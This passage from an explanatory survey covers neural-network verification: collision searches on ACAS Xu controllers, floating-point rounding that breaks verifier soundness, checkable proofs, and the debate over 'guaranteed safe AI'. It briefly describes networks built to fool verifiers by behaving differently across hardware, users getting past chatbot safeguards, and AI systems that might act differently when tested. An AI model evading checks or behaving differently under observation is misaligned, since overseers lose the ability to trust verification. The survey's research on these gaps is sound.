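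3. Run the networks on the rounded states in this set, and keep only those where a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that are left. If there are none, no encounter ends in this piece. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, an encounter can start there and end in a collision.

A collision found this way might occur only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replay each one with the original networks, and if the aircraft don't collide, they make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a collision in the original system or a safety proof for the rounded one. The safety proof does not cover the original system, so anyone relying on it has to install the rounding along with the networks.

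The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft using the original networks collided too. In one case, a fast intruder is catching up with a slower aircraft that is already moving out of its path. The system's instruction to turn takes the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch happens as the intruder's direction passes the point directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −π to π. One of the network's inputs therefore goes from one end of its range to the other, even though the aircraft have barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

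Most of the original networks also violate at least one of the ten properties, so these collisions don't prove that networks satisfying all ten would collide. But the alternating turns in the invented example show why such networks could. The networks that ART corrected would need their own closed-loop check.

Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision when both aircraft were at the same altitude, compared with about one in 21 million when they started at different altitudes. In the 150 million same-altitude encounters, no aircraft using the system collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with that aircraft flying at 882 feet per second.

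Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million pieces. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, so few unmanned aircraft could benefit. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found another real collision. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft can get more than 2,000 feet closer in that time. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to the time between checks.

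An earlier proof for a simpler collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 hours of processor time. The backward search verified the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. However, the earlier method can account for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots, while the backward search assumes there are none.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

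Most verifiers prove that a property holds for the network as a formula over real numbers, but the program that runs on the machine computes something slightly different, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. The rounding error can depend on the order of operations. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 − 100 equals 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100, while 100 − 100 + 0.4 equals 0.4. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 7 or 16 digits, but they are also subject to these errors, and a network may add up thousands of products.

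Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a verifier's results wrong. They trained image classifiers and searched for images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just verified as robust. They found other images close to some of these, within the region MIPVerify had verified as safe, that the running program classified differently. They searched separately for each way of running the network because different software and processors produce different rounding errors.

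*No Soundness in the Real World* focuses more on the order of operations. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so even one machine may not always compute the same function. The paper presents networks built so that their behaviour depends on where they run. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Each of the eight verifiers tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. The eight include DeepPoly, which ART uses for its bounds, and β-CROWN, one of the bounding methods in α,β-CROWN. Verifying such a network in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the formula rather than the computation the hardware performs.

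People built these networks to deceive a verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also measured the problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. He tested a certifier (a program that checks robustness) that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. For three such image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes to the image of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none for changes of 0.14 to 0.3, the sizes for which people normally use the certifier. When he altered the weights, reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points, at least 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates became false.

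Rounding is therefore mostly a concern when the network comes from an untrusted source or when the proof has almost no margin. Many safety proofs for controllers have plenty of margin. With u = −2x, the cart moves from the edge of its invariant at 1 metre to 0.8, so an error of a ten-millionth of a metre makes no difference. Stability proofs have less margin because the required decrease in V approaches zero at the target. Very close to the target, a rounding error can exceed that decrease, so a real system may stay very near the target without settling exactly on it.

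One solution is to include the rounding in the bound. The usual version of this certifier compares the network's highest score with each of the others. It accepts an image if

m > L · ε

where m is the difference between the two scores, ε is the largest permitted change to the image, and L limits how fast the difference can change. The program that actually runs has no such L, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the L of the exact network and separately bounds the rounding error everywhere within ε of the image. In effect, the condition becomes

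m > L · ε + δ

where δ covers the rounding. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, for example, a difference of 0.601 is enough without rounding but not if δ is 0.002. The stricter check still takes only milliseconds per image. It certifies almost as many images as before on all but the CIFAR-10 model, where measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovers most of the loss.

Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. The lookup-table controllers that ReachECO repairs have a similar advantage because they mostly compare inputs with thresholds and count bits.

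Tools made for ordinary software can also verify the program itself, including every rounding step, but they aren't yet reliable enough for networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of them on 912 problems. CBMC solved the most. Its best configuration gave 375 correct answers and 69 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 468 problems. ESBMC made no mistakes in two of its three configurations, but it never solved more than 162 problems.

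### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), verifying the verifier itself is usually infeasible, so a better option is to have it output a proof for a much simpler program to check, which means only the checker has to be correct.

The verifier Marabou produces checkable proofs, but its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, which let them both run the checker and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Checkable proofs can be very large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that the verifier has to switch off some optimizations to produce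 them.

Verifying a controller also requires combining the proof about the network with a proof about the machine. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) does this in theorem provers, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical argument. In the version for Imandra, the network's property enters as an axiom, which the theorem prover accepts without checking, so it would not detect a mistake by the network verifier. The developers plan to import the network proofs as well.

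*TorchLean* (2026) leaves fewer places where such a mismatch can occur. It uses a single formal definition of a network to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates, with explicit rules for floating-point arithmetic. It does not verify all the outside software and hardware that a network may run on. Similarly, Murray checked his theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

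### When the machine does not match the model

If the real machine differs slightly from the equations in a closed-loop proof, the proven property may still hold, depending on how much margin the proof has. That margin may not be obvious from the proof.

Take two controllers for the cart, u = −2x and u = −18x. The first moves the cart from x to 0.8x and the second moves it to −0.8x. For both, |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant and V = x² falls by 36% at every step, so the two have essentially the same proof. They differ greatly in the errors they can tolerate:

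| | u = −2x | u = −18x |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest motor for which the invariant holds | 10 times the assumed strength | 1.11 times |
| Largest sensor error for which it holds | 1 m | 0.11 m |
| Position reading arrives one step late | Settles at the centre | Leaves the track |

In the last row, the cart starts half a metre from the centre and each reading is a tenth of a second old. With u = −2x, the cart moves to 0.4, 0.3, 0.22 and on towards zero. With u = −18x, it moves to −0.4, −1.3, −0.58, 1.76 and then 2.80, so it runs off the two-metre edge of the track within half a second even though the proof is correct.

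ACAS Xu is a more realistic example. According to Bak and Tran, an earlier study simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and limited errors in sensing and control, and found a near mid-air collision in about one in 10,000. They point out that you can't tell from this figure whether the errors or the networks caused the collisions. Their own simulations without errors produced fewer collisions, but they chose the encounters differently, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. The cause is clearer for the robot that Kim and colleagues tested. They attribute the collisions that its shield didn't prevent to gaps between its sensor beams.

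A common remedy is to prove the property for a range of possible behaviour. In one of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the equation for a car's speed includes an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in either direction. In another, a pilot who has been told there is no conflict may accelerate upwards or downwards at an eighth of gravity, or not accelerate at all. A proof has to cover all three choices at every step, but it doesn't cover a pilot who accelerates harder than that.

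A margin can also protect against faults that nobody anticipated. With u = −2x, the cart moves at most 0.2 metres per step while it is inside the invariant, so a reading that is one step old is wrong by at most 0.2 metres. This is well within the 1 metre of sensor error that the controller can tolerate. With u = −18x, the cart can move 1.8 metres in a step, so the same delay can cause an error far larger than the 0.11 metres that this controller can tolerate.

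If nobody knows the equations, engineers can learn a model from measurements and bound its error. With u = −2x, the invariant still holds if the model always predicts the next position to within 0.2 metres. Suppose engineers test the model every 10 centimetres along the track and never find an error above 0.05 metres. To cover the positions in between, they also need a limit on how fast the error can change. Every position is within 5 centimetres of a tested one, so if the error changes by at most 1 metre per metre of track, it never exceeds 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 metres and the proof holds. But no finite number of measurements can establish that limit, so it remains an assumption. Each added state variable also multiplies the number of test points, as it does the number of cells.

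The machine can also monitor the assumptions while it runs by comparing each predicted state with the next measurement. If they differ by more than the proof allows, the machine can stop or switch to a more cautious controller. The warning comes only after a step has gone wrong, so there must be a margin between the invariant and the danger, which for the cart is one metre. Some errors escape this check. If the sensor always reads 30 centimetres too far to the right, every prediction is off by the same 30 centimetres and still matches the next reading.

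### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. They note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must meet very strict safety standards. They expect some AI systems to become at least as dangerous, and argue that those systems should meet standards at least as strict.

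Their next premise is that testing alone can't show that a system meets such a standard. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions similar to those in the test, and widespread use of AI may change the conditions in which a system operates. A system could also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

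They conclude that strong evidence has to come from a model that predicts what the system will do in untested situations. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers with a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Zhu and colleagues' framework has the same parts on a small scale. For their pendulum, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the list of unsafe angles and velocities, and the verifier is the search for a barrier function.

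Dalrymple and colleagues also accept two guarantees weaker than absolute proof: an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model can be a set of models, and where possible it should overestimate the range of what could happen.

### Can anyone write the world model?

The main objection is that, although testing is inadequate, a mathematical model can't do better for the most serious risks. It rests on the premises that a proof's guarantee is only as good as the mathematical description it applies to, and that a description of the worst dangers would have to include human bodies, minds and societies. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful would require predicting what any DNA sequence might do to a person. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this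 to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

Engineers have to use simplified models even though physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. Applying those laws requires starting conditions, such as the state of every relevant cell in a body, and nobody can measure these in enough detail. Even with complete data, the calculation would be far too large. The simplified models have all the same problems as the cart example.

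A better reply is that the world model only has to err on the side of caution. Suppose the DNA machine can make only the sequences on an approved list. Showing that it never makes anything else requires a proof about its software and some confidence in its hardware, but no biology. People still have to decide which sequences are harmless, and the machine is useless for research on new ones. A shield with a small invariant similarly restricts what a controller can do. The practical question is how much useful work an AI system could do within limits that people know how to prove.

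Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Misinformation, for example, is hard to define precisely enough for a proof, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the gap between what people specify and what they intend as a reason to fear advanced AI, but their own proposal also depends on a specification. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. That helps if the specifications have different gaps, but not if they all leave out the same thing. The steel-rolling program that got stuck is a small example of a gap in a specification.

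Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work, as is already happening with proofs. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout his project, including to write the formal proofs in Rocq. He audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself, because the theorem prover could check only whether the proofs were valid, not whether they proved the right thing. An AI system could also write the world model and the specification, but someone would still have to audit them, which is much harder for human biology than for rounding errors.

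Finally, users have to know that the system they are using is the one the proof covers. They can't easily check this for a chatbot on a company's servers, or for a device whose chips they can't inspect. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks that can behave differently on different hardware, so even identical weights don't guarantee that the proof applies.

### What the demonstrations cover

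The available demonstrations are much more modest than the proposal. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. The proof was easier because addition has an exact definition, which "harm" does not. As with the programs of Zhu and colleagues, the proof doesn't apply to the network itself.

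The VNN-COMP proofs about small transformers cover only tiny changes to an image. Simpler checks can handle much larger networks, and Murray notes that researchers have recently applied Lipschitz-based certification to billion-parameter models. Larger proofs of this kind wouldn't settle the dispute, however, because robustness is an input-output property and doesn't require a model of the world.

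The two sides also disagree about policy. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* wants to ban artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to what people can verify would be uncompetitive. A ban would remove that competitive disadvantage wherever it applied. Regulators would still have to decide which world models to accept and how much risk to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally settle the level of risk by collective deliberation.
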